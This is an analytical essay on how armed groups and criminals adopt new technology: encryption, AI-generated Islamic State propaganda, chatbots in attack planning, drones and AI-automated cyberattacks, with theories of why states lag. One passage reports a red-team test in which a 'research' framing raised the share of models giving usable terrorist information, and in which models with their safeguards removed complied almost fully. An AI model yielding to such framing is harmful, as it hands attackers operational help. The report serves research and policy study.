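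Officials who want access to encrypted messages argue that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, car or post, and that a phone company's design decisions should not stop the same judge from authorising a search of messages. The alternatives, informants and surveillance, take time, and Islamic State supporters tended to move from radicalisation to violence much faster than earlier extremists did. Access to messages might have shortened some investigations that otherwise needed dozens of agents.

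Cryptographers reply that anyone who stole or discovered a way in built for police could use it, including criminals and foreign spies, which would put everyone on the service at risk. They also doubt that the people police most want to catch would keep using the service. Encryption software is available from many countries, and much of it is open source, so anyone can copy and adapt it. Pereira thinks a law requiring access would make less sophisticated criminals easier to catch, while skilled ones would switch to services outside its reach.

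The history of criminal phones supports part of this. Traffickers were willing to change services, moving from Phantom Secure to EncroChat, then to Sky ECC and Anom. But they moved because police had closed the old service, which is a stronger reason to leave than learning that a court can order access. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch once they knew such access was possible. Nobody has tested that on a large service.

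Pereira's data also suggest that legal access to encrypted messages would give police limited extra help. Court records mention encrypted apps in fewer than a quarter of the American cases, so many Islamic State supporters apparently took little care to hide their communications. Access would expose these supporters most easily, but police were already catching them through tips, informants and ordinary surveillance. The stronger argument for access is that it might save time and staff, or reveal accomplices whom the other methods miss.

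Britain has gone furthest in testing the question in court. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature lets customers keep the encryption keys to their iCloud storage on their own devices, so Apple cannot open the files. The government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to access iCloud content. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British customers, which appears to have met the demand without creating a way to open files protected by the feature.

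On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, confirmed that the order existed. Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the government had refused to do so for almost two years. Apple and the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty had brought the case, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The government says it never has direct access to Apple's systems and that the order only requires Apple to maintain the help it has long given police.

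In the first half of 2027, the tribunal will consider whether the order is lawful. A government win would not by itself let police read messages sent through WhatsApp or Signal, because the publicly known part of the dispute concerns files stored in iCloud.

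## AI tools in the hands of armed groups and criminals

The company that runs an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT receives every question in readable form and can keep a record of it, unlike the company behind an encrypted messaging app. Even so, Islamic State supporters have used AI tools since 2023, first to make propaganda and later to ask about attacks. Criminals use them to break into computer systems.

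Using AI can mean anything from translating a leaflet to flying a drone that picks its own target, and the evidence for these two uses is very unequal. For each use, it matters whether anyone has documented it, whether it changed what the group could achieve, and whether the state has fallen behind. Most hackers and fraudsters use no violence, so they do not count as armed groups. Their use of AI is still relevant because an insurgency could buy or download the same tools.

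### Generated news bulletins

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. In 2023, an unofficial outlet that supports the Islamic State released a guide to using it while protecting one's privacy, according to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology. The Islamic State's Khorasan branch, based in Afghanistan, has reportedly held AI courses for its propaganda arm since that year, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

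After gunmen attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue in Moscow in March 2024, a news bulletin with AI-generated characters appeared on a chat server that Islamic State supporters used. By mid-May, a programme called News Harvest was releasing bulletins almost every week, with a synthetic presenter and a design that imitated Al Jazeera, according to a Washington Post article that RealClearInvestigations (2024) excerpted.

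A second programme appeared within three days of an attack in Afghanistan's Bamyan province on 17 May 2024. A group calling itself Khurasan TV published its first AI newscast, announcing the Khorasan branch's claim of responsibility, between 18 and 20 May, according to Afghan Witness' *ISKP*.

Researchers disagree about who made these bulletins. GNET (2025) credits the Khorasan branch with the Moscow bulletin, while the Post attributes News Harvest to Islamic State supporters. Videos made by supporters do not amount to adoption by the organisation. The courses are better evidence that the branch itself was involved, and so is the guidance on using AI that Voice of Khorasan, an Islamic State media outlet, published in 2025 (DW, *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?*, 2026).

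Some of the intended audience disliked the bulletins. Afghan Witness found that they had set off an argument among supporters over whether Islam permits such technology. ICSVE, a research centre on violent extremism, studied reactions to similar videos and found that some supporters urged the maker of one series to drop full-body animated characters and show the group's flag instead, while others wanted English editions to reach Western Muslims. Afghan Witness thought in 2024 that this mixed reception might keep AI's role small.

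Despite the objections, supporters have since used AI to "resurrect" dead leaders on video, according to 404 Media. The same article reports that they still get past moderators in much the same ways, such as by rebranding the group's news under the names of other outlets. ISD's *Coordinating Through Chaos* (2026) found that the network is still spread across many platforms, even under pressure from companies and police.

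This suggests that AI made it easier to produce propaganda, which was not what was holding the Islamic State back. The group could already make polished films by 2014. Since then it has struggled to keep them online, and Twitter's mass suspensions hurt it far more than any shortage of presenters. CSIS cites Meta's statement that nearly 40,000 people work on safety and security at the company, and notes that no terrorist group has comparable expertise. It also notes that most propaganda fails to persuade and that extremists often discredit themselves through brutality.

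AI-generated narrators let propagandists avoid using people whom police could identify and arrest, and AI translation spares clandestine movements from having to find multilingual volunteers they can trust. GNET describes a supporter who used an open-source AI tool to circulate Islamic State material in English. Because the tool was open source, no company could stop the supporter by closing an account.

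One supporter's project is weak evidence of how widespread the practice is. Bulletins are much easier to count than recruits, and the evidence that AI has increased the output of propaganda is far stronger than the evidence that it has increased its effect. States are not clearly behind either, because removing propaganda works the same way whether a person or a program made it.

Broekaert and Clarke, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argue that forecasts should start from how the Islamic State took up earlier technologies. The most worrying precedent is its use of drones, which went from filming to regular bombing in less than three years. If AI followed that pattern, harmless-looking use in 2024 would be a poor guide to use in 2026. But a quadcopter that films can also carry a bomb, whereas a program that generates newsreaders has no equivalent second use. The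 general-purpose chatbot is the AI tool whose use might change as the drone's did.

### Chatbots and attack planning

Until recently, most research on AI and terrorism dealt with propaganda and imagined "radicalisation bots". A 2025 article in Small Wars Journal argued that the practical use of AI in planning deserved more attention. DW quotes a December 2025 analysis that found a "notable rise" in such cases that year. It lists attacks and foiled plots in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, Austria and other countries.

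The individual cases are less alarming than the trend. In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after writing a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. The man suspected of starting that year's Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities. Neither case involved an armed group. ChatGPT helped the boy express himself and may have helped the suspect picture what he wanted, but neither needed it to use a knife or light a fire.

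The clearest reported link between a chatbot and an armed group's attack is a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet against several people in May 2026, and the main accused had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. He reportedly turned to both YouTube and ChatGPT for instructions on making an explosive device. It is unclear what ChatGPT added, since YouTube might have been enough, and a court has yet to test the charges.

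Chatbots can also encourage people who are planning attacks. In December 2021 British police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with an AI companion he treated as a girlfriend. Dass told DW that some lone attackers now turn to chatbots for the support that remote planners in conflict zones used to give them, though he does not think machines have replaced the planners.

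Unlike those planners, a chatbot is available at any hour, cannot be killed in an air strike and will not put its user in contact with an informant. But it cannot send money, introduce accomplices or speak for the Islamic State.

Using a chatbot also leaves evidence. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings increasingly contain chat logs in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions or for justification. Police can find messages on a seized phone, but a commercial chatbot also leaves a copy with the company that runs it. That copy can help prevent an attack only if someone looks at it in time. British Columbia has announced that it will sue OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, for failing to report violent conversations by an 18-year-old who carried out a mass school shooting there in February 2026.

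Extremists have shown organised interest in AI, on a modest scale. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who work for Moonshot, an organisation that counters online extremism, found Telegram channels devoted to AI in which extremists traded prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. People who share a subscription are not running a large programme, and they put several people's questions into one account that investigators could obtain. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) reports that a user of a pro-Islamic State website urged others in November 2025 to make AI part of their operations, and that militant groups are experimenting with the technology but are unsure what to do with it.

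### How much help chatbots give

For *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, the UN-backed watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases. About 32% of the answers contained usable information, and the share rose to 42% when the researchers claimed the requests were for research. The models refused about 80% of the questions about explosives but were less strict in other categories. Models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request.

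The test is good evidence that safeguards can fail. But it does not measure how many attackers have asked such questions or acted on the answers, and it does not show whether the answers went beyond what a search engine would have found. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will eventually find most of this material. He argues that a chatbot makes the search faster and more complete, and that a model that answers follow-up questions is more like a coach than a manual.

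Specialists disagree about how much finding instructions helps attackers carry them out. CSIS notes that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, which better information does not fix. It expects AI to make the least skilled attackers modestly more competent. Dass expects many more attacks to involve AI in some way, but does not think AI will increase the number of attacks or their chance of success.

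His distinction also explains why the rising case count is weak evidence of harm. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will have used one, just as almost every attacker now has used a search engine. To show that AI mattered, researchers would have to compare how often plots succeed with and without it, while allowing for the attackers' skills. There are still too few cases to do this, and security agencies rarely release the details.

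On 26 May 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, hosted 368,944 models that generate text, and CSIS warns that extremists could adapt any of them. However, many are variants of the same few originals, and the number available does not measure demand. Still, with so many models available, a government could achieve little by asking a handful of companies to tighten their safeguards.

### Drones that recognise their own targets

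Human pilots have steered, by radio link or cable, nearly all the small drones that armed groups have flown in Iraq, Myanmar, Mali and Colombia, which doesn't require AI. The Houthis' long-range drones can follow a route entered before launch, but this doesn't require AI either, because the drone is only navigating towards a fixed point.

Onboard target recognition uses a small computer on the drone to search the camera's picture for shapes it has learned to recognise, such as a vehicle, and then steer towards the object. In the simplest version, terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone until it is close to the target and the computer takes over. This is useful mainly against jamming. If jamming cuts the link in the final seconds, a drone with terminal guidance can continue, while an ordinary one usually misses or crashes. Jammers did much to keep Myanmar's resistance from regaining its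 lead, so an armed group that fielded such drones could overcome one of the main defences against it.

*Above the Battlefield* (Gamba, 2025) states that Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and the Islamic State already use AI-assisted drones in combat for surveillance and targeted strikes, but it documents no attack in which they did so. The captured Houthi drones it mentions are DJI Mavic 3s, which are ordinary camera quadcopters.

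The suggestion that JNIM has used AI is also easy to misread. Milnes and Lyammouri mostly offered it as a possibility, but a year later DW reported, without new evidence, that researchers "believe" the group had used AI to help modify its drones. Even if the claim is true, it concerns a technician asking a chatbot for advice on modifying a drone that would still need a pilot.

On the published evidence, armed groups have not fielded onboard target recognition. Its use would be harder to detect than a bombing campaign, though, because a video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a person or a program steered it. Investigators could settle the matter by examining wreckage, as Conflict Armament Research did with Houthi missile parts. An image-processing computer and trained software on a drone would be strong evidence of target recognition.

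States are ahead of armed groups and criminals in using AI. Russia has an FPV drone, the Rusak-S, with autonomous terminal guidance, and Gamba describes armed forces using AI to analyse footage from their surveillance drones. CSIS says the war in Ukraine has sped up the use of AI for detecting drones by sound and intercepting them cheaply. States at war also have production capacity and training data that a smuggling network lacks. Ukraine's president has put his country's capacity at 4 million drones a year, and an army that flies drones on that scale collects a huge amount of footage for training software.

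Armed groups also need the technology less than these armies do. Groups in Mali, Colombia and Myanmar already have cable-controlled drones to get around jamming, and the Colombian groups can train pilots quickly. CSIS argues more generally that terrorist groups are cautious about technology and prefer tools that already work, because a failed experiment wastes scarce resources and exposes their members.

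That preference could eventually lead them to adopt AI, as it led them to adopt quadcopters. If drone makers sell reliable target recognition to farmers, rescuers or film crews, insurgents will be able to buy it without developing anything. The lag between states and armed groups would then depend less on the groups' skill than on how soon the feature went on sale and how well makers could restrict it.

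### Banned accounts and fraud

The best direct evidence of criminals using AI comes from the companies whose models they use. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It had found the accounts through automated detection and its own investigations, and it compared what each user had done with a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

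The banned users had employed AI at every stage of their attacks, from first examining a target to doing the final damage. About 67.3% of them, some 560 accounts, used it to write malware and similar tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised AI systems to carry out the successive steps of an attack, and no longer by their technical skill.

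If that is right, it removes one of the barriers that have kept armed groups out of serious hacking. The Islamic State had a former hacker, Junaid Hussain, among its members, but it became known for shootings, bombings and propaganda. By May 2026 researchers had not confidently attributed any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. A group that only needs to direct software could attempt one with far less expertise, although it would still need a reason to prefer disrupting a network to setting off a bomb.

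The 832 accounts are a sample of those who were caught. One person can hold several accounts, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and alter, never appears in a company's records. The number also depends on how hard the company looks, so a rise in bans could mean more crime or better detection. It doesn't measure the number of victims either, because a user who wrote malware may have attacked many companies or none.

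Armed groups would find fraud the easiest criminal use of AI to copy, because they need money more often than exotic weapons. CSIS expects AI to help them with deceptive emails, forged documents, false identities and appeals for fake charities. It bases this on what the technology can do and on terrorists' long habit of borrowing from organised crime, so it is more a forecast than a finding. CSIS also expects the benefits to be uneven, since terrorist groups tend to be worse at fraud than criminals who specialise in it. The Colombian groups and the Mexican cartels, which already have drug income, have less reason to learn fraud than a group that relies on donations.

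### Automated break-ins in autumn 2026

In a blog post on 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on cyber defence, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Criminal hackers were using software that let an AI model carry out an intrusion step by step. Security firms had developed it to test their clients' defences. The hackers ran it on cheap open-weight models or bought access to commercial ones from illegal resellers.

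*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency thought AI attack tools worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from failed attempts and cost little to run. The tools could find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that had gone unnoticed for years. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and they gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might be quieter.

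The same agency had given a different account three weeks earlier. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that software companies were finding far more flaws in their products, with the help of AI, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited flaws. The two statements can both be true, because the earlier one was about newly found flaws, while the autumn's attacks mostly used security gaps that owners had left open. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also predates the rise, as it is part of an annual review that ends on 31 August. In it, the agency expected AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals.

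Japan has published the most detailed figures. Companies there must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Between 1 April and 16 October 2026 the commission received 2,094 reports of unauthorised access, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Of these, 830 arrived in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reported 303 for all of September.

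| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The October rate was five times September's and fifteen times the previous year's. Most leaks were fairly small, with 588 of the 830 affecting fewer than 100,000 people each. But six leaks since April each exposed more than 10 million people, and four of those were reported in October. The total of 260 million people is about twice Japan's population because the commission counts a person once for each leak that affects them. The figures also exclude banks and telecommunications companies, so they understate the number of incidents.

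These are counts of break-ins, and AI's role in them is inferred. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office thinks it highly likely that the attackers used AI to survey targets and to get in, according to *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026), published by the Japanese trade publication ScanNetSecurity. The office points to a pattern of attackers examining public websites exhaustively, entering wherever they find a gap and quickly taking personal data. AI automation would produce that pattern, but so would a large, well-organised gang using older scanning software, especially since the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses.

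At September's rate, the commission would have received about 160 reports in the first 16 days of October, some 670 fewer than it did. Causes other than AI probably explain part of the excess. When attackers get into a cloud provider, every company that stores data there may have to file its own report, so one break-in can produce dozens of reports. A minister warned the public about leaks on 6 October, and on 9 October the government told companies to check their systems. Some of them will have found older intrusions as a result, and the reporting rule counts a leak from the day it is discovered. These factors probably don't explain a fivefold jump by themselves, so it is reasonable to judge that AI played a large part, though nobody can yet put a percentage on it.

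The United States has given fewer numbers. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had used AI since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. The warning's title, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026), sounds more dramatic than its content because an executive order directs the bureau to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. Another federal agency said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

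The FBI also identifies AI partly by behaviour. It looks for rapid decisions, failed attempts corrected at once, and stolen passwords used as soon as they are found. Some packages leave their name in the traffic, which is much better evidence. Mistaken attribution is a risk in such a tense period. American services had suffered widespread outages in the preceding weeks, and officials traced most of them to technical faults.

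It is not clear that any of this amounts to an inversion. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most common package, so states are among the attackers. They are also among the victims, as the package was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. No published evidence places an insurgent or terrorist group among the attackers. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, but, as with the jammers in Mosul, it is difficult to get that protection to everyone who needs it.

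Japan's government responded quickly to the October surge, convening its ministries within days and promising a package of emergency measures by the end of the month. The main difficulty is that most of the vulnerable websites belong to private companies, and each of them has to find and close its own gaps. Colombia has spent a year trying to buy its anti-drone shield, but its army can at least install jammers at its own bases.

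## What predicts an inversion

An inversion needs an armed group that takes up a technology quickly and a state that is slow to match or counter it. Most research explains only the group's side. Political scientists have compared hundreds of armed groups to find out which fly drones, and others have compared the governments that buy military drones with those that don't. Researchers have done much less work on how long a state takes to respond to a group already attacking it, although that delay shaped the wars in Myanmar and Colombia.

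Suppose a group starts using a technology at scale in month G, and the state matches or counters it in month S. The inversion lasts S − G months, and if S comes before G there isn't one. A faster group makes G earlier, which lengthens the inversion if S stays the same. But many states act only after heavy losses. Myanmar's army started buying thousands of commercial drones after Operation 1027, the offensive of October 2023 in which it lost about 150 outposts. For a state like that, S is G plus its reaction time, so how long the inversion lasts depends only on the state. The group's speed matters more against a state that prepares in advance, because a slow group may then adopt the technology too late to gain any lead.

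### Which groups take up drones

*The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* (2023), by Chávez and Swed, is the first statistical study of the question. It compared 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019 to test which characteristics were associated with having a drone programme. Earlier research had mostly described the groups using drones as Iranian-backed jihadists with territory in the Middle East. Iranian sponsorship did matter, but a group's ties to other armed groups were the best predictor. Groups that attacked more intensively and groups in the drug trade were also more likely to adopt drones.

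Allies probably help because they can supply equipment and pass on practical experience. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen began bombing rival forces from quadcopters in mid-2023, and Dass reports that it got the drones with help from the Houthis, despite their religious differences.

Ties could also be a sign that a group is well run, which would attract allies and make it easier to start a drone programme anyway. A group with a programme may not use it at scale. The data also end in 2019, before the coup that started Myanmar's drone war, so they mostly describe a period when far fewer groups had armed drones.

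Drone adoption was rare in those years. Chávez and Swed counted 40 groups that had used drones, about 4% of a population of 998. If ties to other groups tripled the chance of adoption from 4% to 12%, 88 of every 100 well-connected groups would still have no drones. An intelligence service that treated such ties as a warning would get about seven false alarms for each correct warning.

### Groups that hold back

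Rossiter (2018), in *Drone usage by militant groups*, concluded that whether a group used drones depended heavily on the setting of the conflict, the group's aims and its capacity to adopt the technology. A quadcopter is more useful to a group that fights near fixed targets, such as army outposts, for weeks at a time than to an underground cell that plans one attack a year. According to Chávez and Swed (2020), in *Off the Shelf*, Osama bin Laden reportedly discussed using a drone against world leaders at a summit in Italy in 2001, but al-Qaeda preferred a more familiar method.

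Dass's Terrorist Innovation Model, published in March 2026, divides such influences into those inside a group and those outside it. The internal influences fall into three levels. At the strategic level, a group's goals, leaders and ideology determine whether it wants a technology. At the operational level, it needs technical skill, and at the tactical level, it needs access to equipment, which depends on money and territory. The external influences are developments elsewhere that the group can copy, knowledge passed on by others, and adversity, such as a stronger enemy or a shortage of weapons. Dass considers knowledge transfer the most important of these, which agrees with Chávez and Swed's finding about ties.

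Of the factors in the model, leadership is the most likely to be missing from large datasets. Dass attributes the Yemeni branch's adoption of drones to its leader at the time, Khaled Batarfi, who wanted to improve the group's image while it was in decline. Ideology seems to matter less. Dass found almost no religious debate among jihadists about drones, though Islamic State supporters did argue over whether Islam permitted AI-generated newsreaders.

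The model is more useful for asking questions about a particular group than for forecasting. Its influences have no numerical weights, and nearly every insurgency faces a stronger enemy, so adversity can't distinguish groups that adopt the technology from those that don't. Its examples are also mostly groups that adopted drones. Al-Qaeda in 2001 had money, skilled members and a powerful enemy, but chose another method.

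### What an innovation demands of an organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory applies to both states and armed groups. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that two requirements determine how an innovation spreads. The first is financial intensity, the money and other resources an organisation must mobilise to adopt the innovation. The second is organisational capital, an organisation's ability to change how it trains, plans and fights.

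Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so most navies never adopted them and relied on submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive but, in Horowitz's view, need relatively little reorganisation, so money was the main barrier. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group has to change how it recruits and trains.

Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), tested the theory on suicide bombing. He started with 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006 and kept those with more than one attack and at least one death, which left 233 in his statistical models. He used a group's age as a measure of inflexibility, reasoning that older groups have more established habits and more leaders able to block change.

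The results supported him on both age and ties. In one of his models, each additional year of age lowered the odds of adoption by about 5%, and a strong link to al-Qaeda multiplied them by about six. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying them by six raises a 10% chance to 40%. Among religious groups, the estimated probability of adoption was between 50% and 60% in the first five years and fell to 15% by year 22. Among non-religious groups, it never exceeded 7.5%.

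Horowitz counted every group's age up to 2006, so his measure of age really reflects when a group was founded. A group that formed in 1970 and dissolved before Hezbollah's first suicide bombings in the early 1980s could count as 36 years old and as having failed to adopt suicide bombing, although it never had the chance.

Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, found that the case of suicide bombing no longer supported the theory once they corrected problems in the research design. They attribute the spread of suicide bombing to groups' need to overcome technologically superior enemies. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars, they also argued that a group's size was a better measure of its flexibility than its age. Horowitz had already doubted in his article that size would predict the adoption of such a disruptive innovation, and noted that the data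 to test this did not exist.

The theory's distinction between money and organisation is useful for drones even if the test of age is weak. A quadcopter costs little and arrives ready to fly. Chávez and Swed quote someone connected with the Canadian firm that supplied Libya's rebels in 2011 as saying the rebels needed barely a day of training. The firm had an interest in making the training sound easy, and learning to bomb accurately takes longer, but neither the money nor the organisation required excludes many groups.

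A military drone costs millions and needs maintenance crews, secure communications and trained analysts. The theory would therefore predict that cheap drones spread more widely among armed groups than military drones do among states. According to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*, the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023, while the number of armed groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from 6 to 91. The groups' growth rate looks extreme because they started from only 6, but their absolute increase was also larger, at 85 groups compared with 24 states.

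### Why an army with aircraft waits

Research on states mostly concerns these larger drones. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, found that countries facing security threats, including terrorism and territorial disputes, were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were more likely to develop armed drones than regimes that mix the two. A state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it obtained the most advanced models. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, extended the analysis of armed drones to cover 1994 to 2019 and again found that threats were not the only cause.

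Many states at war with insurgents adopted drones early, as we would expect if threats push states to buy them. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, list Iraq, Nigeria and Turkey among the governments that had used armed drones against groups on their own territory. Mali and Myanmar also bought military drones before their opponents carried out drone attacks. But the expensive, high-flying drones these states bought did little to protect their troops from cheap, low-flying ones.

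An army that already controls the air gets less from a cheap drone than its opponents do. Suppose there are 100 enemy positions worth hitting in a month, and a cheap drone could reach 50 of them. A group without aircraft gains all 50. If an army's jets can already hit 70 of the 100, and the two sets overlap at random, the jets cover about 35 of the drone's 50 targets, so the drone adds only about 15.

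A force gains by adopting a drone when B × (1 − a) is greater than C, where B is the drone's benefit to a force with no other aircraft, a is the share of that benefit the adopting force's existing weapons already provide, and C is the burden of adoption. For most armed groups, a is close to zero. For an air force, a is high, and C includes rewriting doctrine and moving money and promotions away from pilots. The same military might have bought small drones eagerly if it had owned no jets. In a similar case from Horowitz's history of naval power, the arrival of much more powerful battleships in the early twentieth century helped Germany catch up with Britain, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

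The calculation treats drones as substitutes for aircraft, but Myanmar's army found that small surveillance drones made its jets more accurate. A commander who considered only bombing would have missed this benefit, so some of the delay was a misjudgement.

Cost and benefit also explain why an army is slow to copy a drone, but not why it is slow to defend against one. Jets do not protect a base from a quadcopter. Jammers seem a poor purchase while attacks are rare, but their value rises sharply once soldiers start dying. If cost and benefit were the whole explanation, states would install jammers within weeks of the first serious attacks. Colombia's experience suggests that the rest of the delay comes from purchasing rules, shortages and the number of places to protect.

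### The drone cases side by side

The table sets out the five wars in which armed groups most clearly gained a lead with drones.

| Group and state | First use | Use at scale | State's response | Adoption lag | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, Iraq | August 2014, for filming | End of 2016 | Iraqi units copied the bombing drones; the coalition brought jammers | About 4 months to copy, longer to defend | Loss of cities and factories, with jammers and air strikes |
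| Houthis, Saudi Arabia | 2016 | About 2019 | Interceptor missiles and air strikes | Nearly 8 years so far, including a long truce | Nothing yet |
| Resistance groups, Myanmar | December 2021 | October 2023 | Thousands of commercial drones, jammers and an appeal to China | About 16 months | The army's drones and jammers, Chinese export controls |
| JNIM and FLA, Mali | September 2023 | Spring 2025 | More air strikes; Russian one-way attack drones from spring 2026 | 12 to 21 months, through Russian forces | Nothing yet |
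| EMC and ELN, Colombia | 2018, to watch coca crops | 2024 | Jammers and a drone battalion, but no national shield | Over 2 years so far | Nothing yet |

The date for the Houthis is the least certain. Chávez and Swed describe three Houthi drone attacks in January 2019 alone, including one on a general taking part in UN peace talks. The defenders intercepted that drone, but the attack still disrupted the meeting. The Houthis were clearly using drones routinely by then, but they may have started doing so earlier.

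The choice of starting point can affect the measured lag more than real differences between states do. Counted from the first resistance strike in December 2021, Myanmar's army took about 38 months to overtake its opponents, not 16. Mali's lag is about 12 months if counted from JNIM's increase in attacks in spring 2025, but 21 months if counted from the separatists' first one-way attack drones at Tinzaouaten. The lag also depends on what counts as a response, since Russian forces in Mali have matched the rebels' drones but have not protected the bases.

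Only two of the five gaps have closed. They took ten months on average, but this understates how long states usually take to catch up, because it leaves out the three gaps that are still open. If Colombia had an effective defence tomorrow, the average would rise to well over a year.

### Testing the predictors

Ties to other groups are the best predictor in the statistics, but they do not predict the largest inversions. Chávez and Swed describe the Islamic State's drone programme as entirely home-grown, without a state sponsor, and Myanmar's new militias learned largely from one another and from online videos. The FLA, which had Ukrainian instructors, and JNIM, which may have learned from its allies, fit the pattern better. Ties probably matter most to groups that adopt a technology after someone else has shown that it works. Pioneers have nobody to learn from, but they are the most likely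 to meet an unprepared enemy.

Iranian sponsorship explains what kind of drones a group has better than whether it gains a lead. ISS Africa's *Drones as weapons* similarly suggests that outside support, territory and technical knowledge influence the type of drone a group acquires. Among the five, only the Houthis had Iran's support. According to Small Wars Journal, the attackers that stood out in the drone attacks of 2018 to 2023 were jihadists in Syria, the resistance in Myanmar, and Iran-backed groups that attacked in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia.

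Of the cases in the table, drug income helps explain only Colombia. Since drones are cheap, under adoption-capacity theory money should not matter much. Drug groups may adopt drones more often because they have more uses for them, such as watching crops and smuggling routes. Colombia's army seized nine drones from a FARC camp in 2002, more than twenty years before drone attacks became common, so wealth and early access were not enough to make attacks common. Attacks by Colombian groups multiplied only after cheap drones improved and the war in Ukraine expanded the supply.

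Age is also a poor predictor. Myanmar's militias were new, which supports Horowitz's theory, but the ELN has fought since the 1960s and carried out 132 drone attacks in the first nine months of 2026. The theory could explain this, because it expects experienced groups to do well with innovations that improve what they already do, and the ELN had long used explosives. But if drones count as a disruptive innovation when young groups adopt them and as an improvement when old ones do, the theory can fit any result. A fair test would require researchers to classify the innovation before seeing who adopts it. The ELN adopted drones more slowly than the EMC, which split from the FARC over its peace process, and this slightly supports the prediction that younger groups adopt faster.

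All five groups attacked frequently, held or moved freely in some territory, and faced an enemy with better weapons, so the table cannot show whether any of these conditions sets them apart from other groups. The additional evidence is strongest for territory, because the Islamic State's drone campaign collapsed as it lost its cities. Territory is therefore a good predictor of how long a group can sustain a campaign, but a weaker predictor of whether the group starts one.

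A state's wealth predicts little. Saudi Arabia is by far the richest of the five and has not found a defence it can afford to sustain, while Myanmar's much poorer government recovered in 16 months. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Houthis' long-range weapons make Saudi Arabia's problem harder, but Colombia is also richer than Myanmar and has taken longer. Regime type is no better a predictor, since the states still behind include an elected government, a monarchy and a military regime.

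Outside help comes closer to predicting which gaps close. Iraq and Myanmar, whose gaps closed, each had help from a major power. The United States brought jammers and aircraft to Iraq, and China sold drones to Myanmar's army and restricted sales to the resistance. But Russia helps Mali and the United States arms Saudi Arabia, and neither gap has closed. China's restrictions depended on its being the resistance's main supplier, and no other foreign helper in the table was in that position.

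With only five cases, some predictors will seem to work by chance. If a yes-or-no trait has nothing to do with whether a gap closed and matches each case with a probability of one half, it has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five. A researcher who tried ten such traits would find at least one perfect match about 27% of the time. An explanation that fits all five wars therefore needs evidence from outside the table.

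### The wars the table leaves out

The table lists wars chosen because an armed group gained a lead, so it exaggerates how often that happens. ACLED found armed groups operating drones in at least 17 countries in 2025, and the table covers four of them. Some of the others may be inversions that nobody has examined, but armed groups with drones are much more common than documented leads over the state.

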